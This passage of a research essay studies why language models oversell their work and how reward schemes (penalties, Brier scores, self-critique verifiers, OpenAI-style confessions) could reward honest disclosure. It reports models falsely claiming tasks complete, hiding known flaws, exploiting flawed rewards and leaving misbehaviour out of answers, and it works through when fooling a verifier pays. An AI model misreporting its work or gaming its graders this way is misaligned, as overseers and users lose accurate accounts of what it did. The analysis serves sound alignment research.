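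Practical signs also suggest that the problem isn't over. Anthropic's guide for developers, *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, has a section on what to do when the model ends its turn before the work is done. In April 2026, Greenblatt gave a 70 percent chance that the behavior he saw would be greatly reduced within a year, and a 45 percent chance that it would be almost gone. These forecasts were for tasks as demanding for future models as his were for Opus 4.6. He thought similar behavior would very likely persist on tasks where even human experts often disagree about the quality of the work.

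### What else could cause overselling

Models can't disclose flaws they don't notice, and even the newest ones misjudge their work. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's finding that, in a biology exercise, Mythos 5.2 overestimated the novelty of minor variations on existing work. A model that makes this mistake will oversell its ideas without realizing it, so a reward for admitting weaknesses would do little to stop it.

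This doesn't explain the flawed dataset as easily, since the model found the problem as soon as Greenblatt asked. But asking about problems also hints that there may be one. When Greenblatt once asked a model to look for issues in work that had none, the model took the request as a sign that he knew of one and repeatedly asked him where it was. A quick answer therefore shows that the model can see the flaw, but not that it had already seen it when it wrote its report.

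Limits on length probably explain some of the unfinished work. A model's context window is the amount of text it can take in at once. Greenblatt often saw Opus 4.5 declare a task finished just before it filled its window of 200,000 tokens, or pieces of words. With Opus 4.6, which has a window of a million tokens, the problem tended to start later, at around 500,000 to 700,000. Developers also train models to be brief because long answers cost more to produce. Nolan reports that when a director at the chipmaker AMD complained that Claude Code had become lazy, Anthropic partly blamed an attempt to make the model more concise.

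These limits give a model a reason to stop early but little reason to hide that it did, because a disclosure such as "I skipped the last two files" takes only six words.

Some of the soothing limitations sections that models write may also come from imitating scientific papers, in which scientists often admit minor weaknesses and avoid deeper ones. But imitation alone can't explain the increase in approval of wrong outputs that Wen and colleagues found. Their models had already learned to imitate example answers before reinforcement learning began, and approval of their wrong outputs then rose by another 18 to 24 points.

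Rewards for finishing are the hardest alternative to separate from Greenblatt's explanation, because they also involve the grader. If a grader gives points for completed work but can't tell whether the work is complete, a model gains by claiming that it is, however the grader treats admitted flaws. According to Nolan, OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that Codex sometimes claimed to have completed extremely difficult or impossible tasks, such as modifying code that didn't exist. To stop models from quitting early, Greenblatt required them to declare, before exiting, that they had thoroughly completed the task. They sometimes declared this when it wasn't true.

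A reward for finishing explains the skipped files well but the dataset less well, since there the model produced what the user asked for and didn't mention what was wrong with it. Better checks on whether work is complete would address a reward for finishing, but if models are losing points for the flaws they admit, the grader has to change how it scores those admissions.

### Two copies of the same model

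A developer could measure the grader's effect by training two copies of one model that differ only in how the grader scores disclosed flaws. Both copies would get the same hard-to-check tasks, length limits and reward for finishing. For the first copy, the grader would make the full deduction for every known flaw, including those the model admitted. For the second, it would cut the deduction by 80 percent for flaws the model disclosed.

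The researchers would then give both copies new tasks containing known flaws, such as search results in which the only traffic study comes from another city. They would record whether each report mentioned the flaw, and only afterwards ask the model whether there were any issues. The second step would separate flaws the model can't identify from those it can identify but left out of its report.

In an invented example, each copy could identify 80 out of 100 flaws when asked, but the first had volunteered 20 of those 80 in its reports and the second had volunteered 60.

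| Copy | Identified when asked | Volunteered | Left out, as a share of those identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full deduction for admitted flaws | 80 | 20 | 75% |
| 80 percent of the deduction restored | 80 | 60 | 25% |

If the gap was too large for chance to explain and held up when the researchers repeated the training, they could attribute it to the scoring of disclosed flaws. If both copies left out the same share, this would count against Greenblatt's explanation. The second copy might also identify more flaws when asked, which would suggest that the refund had led it to look harder. Some tasks should contain no planted flaws, so the researchers can see whether either copy invents problems.

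None of the studies above made this comparison. Wen and colleagues came closest, by testing the same models before and after training on imperfect rewards. Their results show the overall effect of that training but don't isolate the effect of penalizing an admission. OpenAI's work on confessions doesn't isolate it either, because OpenAI rewarded admissions in a report separate from the model's answer.

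The test wouldn't necessarily need a leading model, since Wen and colleagues found large effects in models with 7 billion parameters. But the model would have to recognize most of the planted flaws when asked, or the researchers would have too few recognized flaws to compare.

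## Scoring rules that pay for accurate doubt

A grader that deducts points for flaws has to find them first. When a question has a known answer, the grader can instead ask the model how confident it is in its answer and score that confidence by whether the answer is right. A model that overstates its confidence then loses points whenever it is wrong, even if the grader never finds the flaw in its reasoning.

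### Why guessing beats "I don't know"

Most tests of language models give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for everything else, including "I don't know". A guess with a 10 percent chance of being right therefore scores 0.1 points more on average than admitting ignorance. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, show that under this kind of grading a model never does better by declining to answer, however unsure it is. They found right-or-wrong grading in nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined. The tenth uses an AI judge with a 10-point scale, but under its rubric "I don't know" may still score lower than an answer containing invented facts.

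Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold $t$ in the question itself. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a mistake costs $t/(1-t)$ points. If the model is right with probability $a$, answering earns on average

$$a - (1-a)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{a-t}{1-t}$$

which is above zero only when $a$ is greater than $t$. At $t = 0.75$ a mistake costs 3 points. A model that is 80 percent sure gains 0.2 points on average by answering, and one that is 70 percent sure loses 0.2. The grader could get the same effect without a penalty by awarding 0.75 points for "I don't know".

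The confidence threshold for answering should depend on how much harm a mistake would do, so no single value suits every question. If the question doesn't state the threshold, a cautious model can suit some users and a bolder one others. Stating it lets a single model, in principle, do best at every threshold by answering only when its confidence is high enough.

### Whether models act on a stated penalty

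*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that a rule like this gives a model an incentive but doesn't ensure that it can estimate its chance of being right. Models may also fail to use the estimates they can make.

In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) told models they would lose points for a mistake, with penalties ranging from 0.1 to 100. The models almost never declined to answer, even when the penalty made declining the better choice on most questions. Yet they could often have scored better by using their stated confidence to decide when to decline. On a set of very hard questions with penalties of 10 or more, GPT-5-nano averaged −0.69 on a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty. It would have averaged about zero if it had declined whenever its stated confidence was too low to justify answering at that penalty.

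Other studies found that models do decline more often as the stated threshold rises. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, found this for Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 4,326 factual questions. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports the same for Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. But with penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models in Kalai and colleagues' study scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering.

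Some studies found that models responded to the penalty and others found that they didn't, which may be because the studies used different models and questions. All of them found that models of that generation answered too often when mistakes were heavily penalized. Stating the penalty in a prompt is therefore not enough, and researchers have begun adding it to the training reward.

### The Brier score

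A threshold gets only an answer or a refusal out of the model. A proper scoring rule gets a probability, and gives the best average score to a model that reports its true one. The best-known rule is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950. Let $q$ be the stated confidence, and let $y$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The loss is $(q-y)^2$, and its average is

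$$a(1-q)^2 + (1-a)\,q^2 = a(1-a) + (q-a)^2$$

The model can't reduce the first part by changing the number it reports. The second part is the extra loss from misreporting, and it is zero when $q = a$. If the true probability is 0.6, reporting 0.6 gives an expected loss of 0.24, reporting 0.8 gives 0.28, and reporting 1 gives 0.40.

The rule has a loophole when the forecaster also chooses the answer. A model could reply that the capital of Australia is Paris, state a confidence of 0 and lose nothing. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, close it by adding a point for being right:

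$$R = y - (q-y)^2$$

A model that reports its confidence accurately now scores $a^2$ on average. An answer with a 0.6 probability of being correct averages 0.36, while a deliberate mistake scores zero, so the best available answer always has the highest expected score.

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, prove that the formula can favor a deliberate mistake over a sincere answer if the Brier term counts for more than the point for correctness. Suppose a developer doubles the term to push harder for honesty. A sincere answer with a 40 percent chance of being right then averages $0.4 - 2 \times 0.24 = -0.08$, so the deliberate mistake, which scores zero, is the better choice. Tan and colleagues found that models learn to exploit rewards with this fault on ordinary datasets. A bonus for admitting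 a flaw fails in the same way when it exceeds the deduction for the flaw.

The Brier reward and the confidence threshold are closely related. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) rescales the threshold rewards to $1-t$ for a right answer and $-t$ for a wrong one. A model that states confidence $q$ should answer at every threshold below $q$ and decline at the rest. A right answer then earns an average of $q - q^2/2$ over all thresholds from 0 to 1, and a wrong one earns $-q^2/2$. Doubling both gives the Brier reward that Damani and colleagues use.

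### What the training achieved

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, in two separate runs. One run used 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. The researchers removed one or both of those paragraphs from two thirds of the questions so that the model would often have good reason for doubt. The other run used 15,000 mathematics problems. In both runs, the model wrote an answer, then an analysis of its uncertainty, then a confidence score.

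The table compares this training with the usual right-or-wrong reward. Calibration error is the average gap, in percentage points, between stated confidence and accuracy.

| Test | Accuracy, usual reward | Accuracy, Brier reward | Calibration error, usual reward | Calibration error, Brier reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 63.0 | 62.1 | 37 | 3 |
| Six other sets, after HotpotQA training | 53.9 | 56.2 | 46 | 21 |
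| Mathematics | 72.9 | 72.7 | 26 | 10 |
| Five other sets, after mathematics training | 52.5 | 50.9 | 49 | 25 |

Calibration improved a great deal, with little or no loss of accuracy. Most of the improvement came from the reward. Prompting the conventionally trained model to analyze its uncertainty, without changing the reward, only reduced its calibration error on HotpotQA from 37 points to 34.

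An error of 3 points is less impressive than it sounds, because a model that stated 62 percent confidence on every HotpotQA question would be almost perfectly calibrated without distinguishing one question from another. That model's Brier loss would be about 0.235, compared with 0.21 for the trained model. If we pick one of the trained model's right answers and one of its wrong ones at random, the right one has the higher confidence about 69 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. Its confidence scores therefore help a little in identifying which answers to doubt. On unfamiliar questions, the scores were still off by more than 20 points.

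A later method trains one model to follow whatever threshold the user states. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traces much of the failure of earlier attempts to a routine step in the training algorithm. The algorithm takes the rewards for several answers to the same question, subtracts their average from each, and divides by their spread. Suppose the model answers wrongly half the time and declines to answer the other half. At a threshold of 0.5 the rewards are −1 and 0, and at 0.9 they are −9 and 0. After the division, both pairs become −1 and +1, so the larger penalty has no effect on what the model learns.

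He and colleagues dropped the division and gradually scaled down the rewards at high thresholds, which kept the largest penalties from outweighing everything else. As the stated threshold rose from 0.1 to 0.9, a model with 4 billion parameters went from declining about 19 percent of questions to about 49 percent. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68 to 81 percent, below the 90 percent requested.

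Obscure facts remained a problem on SimpleQA-Verified, where a larger model with 30 billion parameters answered only 8 percent of questions correctly when it had to answer them all. When it could decline, its accuracy on the questions it answered was still an average of 37 percentage points below the stated threshold, the same shortfall as after ordinary training. But it lost fewer points overall because it answered less often.

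### How often current models guess

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual knowledge updated in October 2026, measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it could have admitted that it didn't know. The rate is the number of wrong answers divided by all responses that weren't correct, including partial answers and refusals. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest rates, at 4 percent.

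Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, 79 percent, and the highest net score, 67. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so about 12 percent of the model's answers must be wrong, which is more than half of the 21 percent it didn't get right. It also guesses far more readily than the two Gemini models.

Whether guessing is a fault depends on the penalty for mistakes. A net score subtracts 1 point for each mistake, so guessing is worthwhile above 50 percent confidence. If the penalty were 9 points and Fable 5.2 answered the same questions, with 79 percent right and 12 percent wrong, it would score $79 - 9 \times 12 = -29$. A hypothetical model that answered only 60 percent of the questions correctly and guessed wrong on 4 percent of the rest would score about 46. With a 1-point penalty, Fable 5.2 would beat it 67 to 58.

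A model that knows little can also easily get a low guessing rate. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate, at 8 percent, and a model that refused every question would have a rate of zero. Models also know more than they used to. When Artificial Analysis launched the test in November 2025, all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one. The figures don't show how much of the difference between models comes from the rewards their developers used.

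### Arguments without an answer key

Scoring rules need a known outcome, which the congestion argument lacks. No record will ever settle whether the city *should* adopt the charge, and the traffic counts that could test the argument's forecast will come too late for training. Developers could instead use charges that other cities introduced years ago and withhold the results, but those results may already be in the model's training data.

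Kalai and colleagues suggest treating a long answer as an error if it contains any falsehood, or grading it by how many it contains. Either method would work for a biography, but neither would penalize the version of the congestion argument that leaves out its single study, because every sentence in that version may be true.

The council can't tell from a "70 percent", even a well-calibrated one, whether to question the single study, the bus revenue or something else. Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025) add in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* that a number can imply more precision than the speaker has. But a program can score a number, which avoids the bias that reward models have against hedged wording.

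### Predicting an expert's verdict

A later expert judgment can substitute for an outcome. The model could state the probability that a traffic economist who spent a day on the argument and its sources would find the forecast well supported. The verdict would arrive within days. The method can also be used in philosophy, where a specialist can judge whether an argument holds up even though nothing will ever prove its conclusion.

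The scoring rule makes the model honest about its chances of approval, but it also gives the model a reason to hide flaws, because the model writes the argument as well as the prediction. Suppose the economist would approve the argument 80 percent of the time if the model hides the single study and 50 percent if the model admits it. Under the formula that Damani and colleagues use, with approval in place of correctness, a model that predicts these chances accurately has an expected reward of $0.8^2 = 0.64$ for hiding the study and $0.5^2 = 0.25$ for admitting it. Hiding the study still scores better without the point for approval. The expected Brier loss is 0.16 for hiding it and 0.25 for admitting it, because the verdict is easier to predict when approval is 80 percent likely than when it is 50 percent likely.

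Developers could give the economist the model's search results, so the model gains little by hiding the study. They could also have the model predict verdicts on arguments that someone else wrote, or let the score for the prediction affect only the prediction, not the argument before it.

The verdicts themselves may still be unreliable. The specialists who rated critiques for Cooper and colleagues sometimes disagreed widely, and in Wen and colleagues' experiment, evaluators approved more wrong answers after the model had trained on imperfect grades. A model that predicts such verdicts perfectly has learned what convinces evaluators, even when they are wrong.

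### Scoring each premise

Another option is to ask for a probability for every premise instead of one for the whole case. The probabilities below are invented.

| Premise | Stated probability | How a grader could check it |
|---|---|---|
| The study reports an 18 percent fall in traffic | 0.98 | Read the study |
| At least one other study supports the figure | 0.05 | Read the search results |
| Most cities with a similar charge saw a similar fall | 0.50 | Commission a review |
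| Drivers here will respond as they did there | 0.60 | Count traffic after the charge begins |

The second row amounts to a disclosed weakness, and the grader can check it the same day. If the model had written 0.9 there, its expected loss would have been about 0.77 instead of 0.05. The last row can't be checked yet, but the council can now see which premises are in doubt.

Researchers have built parts of this. Tan and colleagues describe a method that gives each sentence of a long answer a confidence score and rewards that score based on whether the sentence is factually correct. *RL-ARC* (2026) trains models on the confidence they state both during their reasoning and in their final answer. Both methods need a way to check whether an answer or a sentence is right.

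The list of premises is the weak point. A model that writes its own list can fill it with safe entries, such as the claim that the city has buses, and lose almost nothing on any of them. If the grader writes the list, it has to think to ask about other studies, just as the author of a rubric would. Weighting each premise by how much of the argument depends on it would make the safe entries count for less, but wouldn't add any missing premises.

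A grader can check whether some probabilities are consistent without knowing the outcome. If an argument requires two premises and the model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, it can't consistently claim more than a 40 percent chance that both hold. This test works for moral arguments as well as traffic forecasts, and some forms of debate also put probabilities on subclaims. But a model can pass the test by raising the 0.4 to 0.9, and for a premise such as "future people matter as much as present ones", no later event will give the grader a reason to penalize the change.

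## Adding a checked self-critique to the score

A model can use a self-critique to identify which step of its argument to doubt, which it can't do with a confidence score alone. But the grader then has to check the critique as well as the argument. Researchers have tried this mostly on mathematical proofs, because experts can usually agree on whether a step follows.

### Models that approve their own faulty proofs

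When a grader only compares a model's final answer with an answer key, bad reasoning can earn full marks if the answer happens to be right. Many proofs also have no final answer to compare. Shao, Luo and colleagues at the Chinese company DeepSeek therefore trained a verifier to read whole proofs and look for errors (*DeepSeekMath-V2*, 2025). The model that wrote the proofs could use the verifier's objections to improve them. But when the researchers asked the model to write and assess a proof in one response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the verifier easily found flaws.

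A model can also recognize that an answer is poor without stating what is wrong with it. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, looked for this gap in models that summarized short texts. To choose the better of two summaries a model had written, the researchers either took the one the model thought less likely to contain a flaw, or had the model criticize both and took the one whose critique people found less serious. The first method worked better, so the critiques left out something the model could detect. Larger models wrote better critiques, but the gap stayed about the same.

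This doesn't show concealment, because the models had learned to critique by imitating people and no reward encouraged them to hide anything. A model might also recognize a weak summary by its careless writing style but be unable to turn that cue into a useful objection. On addition and reading comprehension problems, by contrast, critiques worked better than probabilities.

Even incomplete critiques helped people find flaws. When the writer of a summary had deliberately hidden a flaw in it, readers found it 27 percent of the time on their own and 45 percent of the time with the model's critiques. If $p$ rises from 0.27 to 0.45 in the earlier formula, with $L = 3$, the bonus needed for disclosure falls from about 2.2 points to 1.65.

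Models also judge their own work too kindly. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, had models write code patches and rate how likely each patch was to be correct, either in the same response or in a new conversation where the patch came from the user. Software tests then showed which patches worked. In a new conversation, a working patch got a higher rating than a failing one about 99 percent of the time. When the model rated the patch in the same response, this fell to 89 percent, mostly because failing patches got higher ratings. More room to reason made no consistent difference.

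Earlier studies, such as *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), compared models' ratings of their own texts with their ratings of other texts. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that a strong model may prefer its own text because that text is better. Khullar and colleagues avoid this problem by changing only how the work is presented.

They also found that telling a model it had written the code barely changed its ratings. By contrast, in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), all ten judges gave higher scores to text labeled as their own than to text labeled as another model's. The effect of labels may depend on the kind of work.

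DeepSeek asks for a proof and an assessment in one response, the setup in which Khullar and colleagues found the strongest bias. Developers can reduce this bias by asking for the critique in a new conversation. But that doesn't change the reward, so any incentive for the model to approve its own work remains.

### A verifier and a check on its objections

To train the verifier, Shao and colleagues collected 17,503 contest problems and had a model write proofs. Mathematicians scored a sample of these proofs, giving 1 to complete and rigorous proofs, 0.5 to sound proofs with minor errors or omissions, and 0 to proofs with a fatal flaw. The verifier learned to list a proof's flaws and then score it. Its reward was 1 minus the difference between its score and the mathematicians'.

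The verifier could still earn its reward by giving a bad proof the right score and inventing flaws to justify it. The researchers therefore trained a meta-verifier, a model that checks whether the flaws in a critique exist and justify the score. They multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating. The average rating of the verifier's critiques then rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores stayed as accurate as before. Those ratings came from the meta-verifier itself, so they aren't independent evidence that the critiques improved.

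The researchers then used the verifier to train the model that writes the proofs. This model ends each response with a critique of its proof and a score for it. Let $s$ be the verifier's score for the proof, $\hat{s}$ the model's own score, and $Q$ the quality of the critique, from 0 to 1. If the response follows the required format, the reward is

$$R = 0.76\,s + 0.24\,(1 - |\hat{s} - s|)\,Q$$

The table shows the reward when the critique gets full marks for quality.

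| Verifier's score | Model scores itself 0 | Model scores itself 0.5 | Model scores itself 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 1 |

A worthless proof earns 0.24 if the model admits the proof is worthless and 0 if the model calls it correct. A sound proof earns 1 if the model recognizes it as sound and 0.76 if the model calls it worthless. Earning 0.88 for a sound proof would be hard in practice, because the model would have to name a flaw that doesn't exist, and the meta-verifier should reject that claim.

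Admitting a flaw never makes up for a worse proof. A worthless proof can score at most 0.24, while a proof with minor errors scores 0.50 even with a badly wrong self-score. Planting flaws therefore doesn't help the model, which gains most by fixing the flaws it finds before it responds.

### When a false claim still pays

The table assumes that the verifier's score is right. Suppose instead that a proof has a fatal flaw that the model knows about, and that the verifier misses it with probability $m$. This is $1-p$ in the earlier notation. If the model calls the proof correct, it earns 1 when the verifier misses the flaw and 0 otherwise. If it admits the flaw, it earns 0.76 when the verifier misses it and 0.24 otherwise. The averages are

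$$\text{claim: } m \qquad\qquad \text{admit: } 0.76\,m + 0.24\,(1-m) = 0.24 + 0.52\,m$$

so a false claim pays only when $m$ is above 0.5. With $m = 0.3$, claiming earns 0.30 and admitting about 0.40. With $m = 0.7$, claiming earns 0.70 and admitting 0.60.

Changing the 0.24 wouldn't move this threshold. The proof's score is the same whatever the model writes in its critique, so the self-score affects the reward only through how well it predicts the verifier's verdict, and a larger weight only makes that prediction count for more. The formula also isn't a proper scoring rule, because a model that thinks its proof has a 60 percent chance of being accepted does best by giving itself a 1, just as if it were certain.

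The calculation changes if the admission alerts the verifier to the flaw. The verifier then scores the proof 0 and admitting always earns 0.24, so a false claim earns more on average whenever $m$ is above 0.24. Developers could raise this threshold by giving the critique more weight, but not beyond half of the total. At a weight of 0.6, a deliberately worthless proof with an honest critique would earn 0.6, while a sincere attempt with an even chance of passing would average 0.5.

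It is safer to hide the critique from the grader that scores the main answer. DeepSeek's verification prompt contains the problem and the proof but not the critique. A remark inside the proof, such as "I have not justified this step", would still reach the verifier, so the model has to put its doubts in the critique to avoid losing points for them.

In *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, Moshkov, Ge and colleagues at NVIDIA (2026) tested three versions of one model as verifiers on 300 proofs, using a jury of three other AI models to decide which proofs were correct. Each version judged every proof eight times, and the researchers counted a proof as accepted only if all eight judgments gave it full marks. The general-purpose version accepted 31.6 percent of the incorrect proofs, which is between the two thresholds, so a model that knew its proof was wrong would do better to admit it if the critique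 stayed separate, but not if the admission alerted the verifier. Two versions with further training in mathematics accepted 12.4 and 4.5 percent, below both thresholds, so with either of them the model would do better to admit the error in both cases.

Requiring both specialized versions to agree on all sixteen judgments cut false acceptances to 1.1 percent, but it also rejected 81.3 percent of the correct proofs. That was acceptable for a system that could keep trying until it found one good proof, but using the same rule as a training reward would give low scores to most good work.

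Verifiers also miss some flaws almost every time, which averages don't show. One wrong proof relied on an invalid symmetry argument but received full marks in all 24 judgments. At the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), both the system's own verifiers and the separate jury credited proofs to two problems, but the official graders gave each proof one point out of seven. For flaws like these, $m$ is close to 1, and DeepSeek's reward would favor a false claim of correctness from a model that knew about the flaw. However, a model trained by the same verifier may well miss the same flaws and so be unable to admit them.

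### The single study under this reward

Suppose a verifier for policy arguments gives the congestion argument 0.5 when it detects the reliance on a single study and 1 when it doesn't. As before, it detects the reliance three times in ten. A model that doesn't disclose the reliance and gives itself a 1 earns 0.50 when the verifier detects it and 1 otherwise, an average of 0.85. A model that discloses it in the self-critique and gives itself 0.5 earns 0.62 when the verifier detects it and 0.88 otherwise, an average of 0.80. The checked self-critique narrows the gap between silence and disclosure, but silence still scores higher.

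Admitting a flaw that the verifier misses lowers the model's score even if the meta-verifier confirms the flaw, because the formula first compares the self-score with the verifier's score. Developers could instead give the critique its full 0.24 whenever the meta-verifier confirms that the flaw is real and as serious as the model claims. The model would then earn 1 instead of 0.88 for disclosing a flaw that the verifier misses. The table compares the arrangements.

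| Arrangement | Silent | Discloses |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier doesn't see the critique | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Disclosure alerts the verifier | 0.85 | 0.62 |
| Confirmed flaws earn full credit, even if the verifier missed them | 0.85 | 0.89 |

Under the last arrangement, the model does better by disclosing a flaw whenever the verifier has any chance of finding it. A flawless argument still earns 1 if the verifier recognizes it as flawless, so the model gains nothing by planting a flaw to disclose. The drawback is that a flawed argument keeps the undeserved 0.76 when the verifier misses the flaw. Developers could use the confirmed flaws to train the next version of the verifier to miss fewer of them. No experiment has tested this change to the formula, and it depends on the meta-verifier reliably recognizing real flaws.

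### Flaws that the critique leaves out

The meta-verifier checks only the flaws that a critique reports. Its instructions tell it to accept a critique that reports no flaws, even if the proof has obvious errors. Comparing the critique's score with the verifier's is supposed to catch such a critique, but this checks only the total score. A critique that names one of a proof's three fatal flaws and scores the proof 0 still earns the full 0.24.

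The instructions also discourage uncertain admissions. A critique that mixes real flaws with false ones gets a quality rating of 0.5. Suppose the model has found one certain fatal flaw and suspects another with 70 percent confidence. Reporting only the certain flaw earns 0.24. Reporting both earns 0.24 if the suspicion is right and 0.12 if it is wrong, which averages about 0.20. The rule keeps models from padding their critiques, but it also deprives the reader of a warning that would probably have been correct.

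*AdvancedMathBench* (2026) instead compares critiques with experts' notes on what is wrong with each proof. A critique earns 1 for an exact match, 0.75 for a basic match, 0.5 for a poor match and 0 for the opposite verdict. If a critique correctly names the first fatal error, objections to later steps don't count as false. The notes let the grader see when a critique has missed the main problem, but experts have to write them for every proof used in training.

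### Contest marks and a missing comparison

Shao and colleagues tested whether the model could use its self-scores to improve its proofs. On problems from the 2024 IMO shortlist, it wrote a proof and a critique, then revised its work up to seven times, stopping if it gave itself a perfect score. On average, the proofs improved substantially with more revisions. The researchers ran 32 such attempts at each problem, and the proofs the model rated highest scored well above the average.

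In these tests the verifier judged the results, and the model had been trained to predict that verifier's scores, so some agreement between them was expected. The contest results are more independent because mathematicians marked the final proofs. With a much larger search, in which each proof had to pass 64 checks, the model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 IMO and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition where the best human score was 90.

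When the model didn't fully solve a problem, it typically identified the real flaws in its proof. This result bears most directly on candor, but the researchers don't report how often it happened. They also didn't train a version without the 0.24 for self-critique, so we can't tell from the contest marks how much that part of the reward contributed.

Moshkov and colleagues largely copied DeepSeek's reward but set the weight of the self-critique to zero. Their system scored 30 out of 42 at the 2026 IMO, one point above the gold-medal cutoff, so a system can produce very good proofs without a reward for self-critique. But this one relied on separate verifiers to find flaws, and one of its three models had learned from example proofs that included self-evaluations. The researchers also didn't compare training with and without the self-critique reward.

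Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) came closest to that comparison in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*. They trained three small models on mathematics problems with known answers, rewarding them for solving problems, for judging whether their own solutions were right, or for both. The table gives average accuracy on six sets of problems.

| Reward | 1.5 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion |
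|---|---|---|---|
| Solving only | 20.2 | 28.5 | 38.9 |
| Judging only | 21.7 | 29.5 | 38.4 |
| Both in every training step | 21.1 | 28.5 | 37.2 |
| Alternating phases | 22.7 | 29.4 | 40.3 |

Learning to judge their own solutions made the models about as good at solving problems as training them directly to solve problems did. But training the 3-billion-parameter model only to solve problems lowered its accuracy at judging another model's solutions from 59.8 to 55.2 percent, while training it to judge raised that accuracy to 65.7 percent.

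Combining the rewards in every step, as DeepSeek does, worked less well than alternating between them. This is another argument for keeping the two rewards apart, though the differences are only about one to three points. The models also only had to judge whether a solution was right, and an answer key determined whether their judgments were correct. They didn't have to explain what was wrong, and there was no verifier they could fool.

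### Self-critique outside mathematics

In 2026, researchers applied related methods to other subjects, mostly ones where answers could still be checked. *AudioRSI* (2026) trained models to answer questions about sound recordings. A reward that combined an answer check with self-critique was more effective than the answer check alone or the answer check with an unchanging AI judge, but it required 56 rounds of critique for every 8 answers. *ReCrit* (2026) used science questions with fixed answers. It rewarded models for correcting a mistake after criticism and penalized them for giving up a right answer.

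Instruction following is harder to check because a response can meet some requirements and miss others. In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) broke each instruction into a checklist and had the model judge its own responses item by item. Training the model also changed the judge, which learned to answer "yes" to almost everything. The model's reward rose while its score on a test graded by a program fell from 73.9 to 55.1 percent. To prevent this, the researchers had to keep training the judge on examples with known answers and penalize it for approving too much. DeepSeek was less exposed to this problem because it trained the verifier before using it to train the proof writer.

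Creative writing and research reports have no correct answer to check against. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) trained a separate 8-billion-parameter critic, scoring its critiques on their quality and on how much they improved the revised text. This critic did better than a much larger one without this training, and better than critics trained on either score alone.

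Rewarding improvement favors critiques that identify flaws the writer can fix, such as a wrong bus fare. If only one relevant study exists, the writer can do little in the next draft except admit this, and the critique earns credit only if the grader rewards that admission.

### What a policy argument would need

The meta-verifier's job is easier to transfer because a grader with the search results can quickly confirm that the argument relies on a single study. Confirming that local drivers might respond differently takes more judgment, but the grader still has a specific objection to assess.

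It is much harder to decide when an argument deserves full marks. In its last two rounds of training, DeepSeek labeled new proofs automatically. It ran the verifier many times on each proof and gave it a 1 if no run found a flaw that the meta-verifier confirmed. Nearly every policy argument has some valid objection, so with enough runs almost none would pass. Saunders and colleagues similarly note that on subjective tasks it may be impossible to write an answer that nobody can fault. The grader would have to weigh each objection, for example by how central and strong it is, but AI reviewers are less reliable at weighing flaws than at finding them.

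Developers could make omissions easier to catch by training partly on arguments with planted flaws, like those in the proposed test of two model copies, and listing each flaw in notes for the grader. The grader could then check each critique against those notes, as *AdvancedMathBench* does with proofs. Developers could also use these arguments to measure how often the verifier misses each kind of flaw without the notes. If the verifier missed more than half of the unrepresentative studies, DeepSeek's formula would still reward the model for leaving them out of its critique.

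## Confessions: a second output rewarded only for honesty

DeepSeek trains the model on the sum of its scores for the proof and the self-critique. OpenAI's confessions method rewards the answer and the report on that answer separately.

The model first answers as usual. It then receives a system message, which carries instructions from the developer instead of the user, and writes a report on that answer. In the report, the model lists every instruction and goal the answer should have met, including unstated ones, and explains whether the answer met each one and why. It ends with any uncertainties or difficult judgment calls. A separate reward model scores the report on how complete the list is, how accurate the analysis is and how well it covers the uncertainties. OpenAI applies this reward only to the report, so an admission doesn't change the reward for the answer.

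Barak and colleagues compare the arrangement to an anonymous tip line where a model can turn itself in. Unlike a human offender, the model collects the reward for the tip and keeps any reward it earned by misbehaving.

### Two rewards instead of one

In the congestion example, a bonus inside the answer's score could not exceed 3 points, or the model would gain by planting flaws. A reward for the confession has no such limit. Even if a confession that reveals the study earned 5 points, training would use those points to adjust only the confession, so they would not raise the score of an answer with a planted flaw.

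However, the answer still scores 2.1 points higher when it leaves the study out, so training favors leaving it out. The council reads that answer and learns about the study only if someone shows it the confession. In OpenAI's tests, models likewise sometimes hid bad behavior in the main answer and acknowledged it in the confession.

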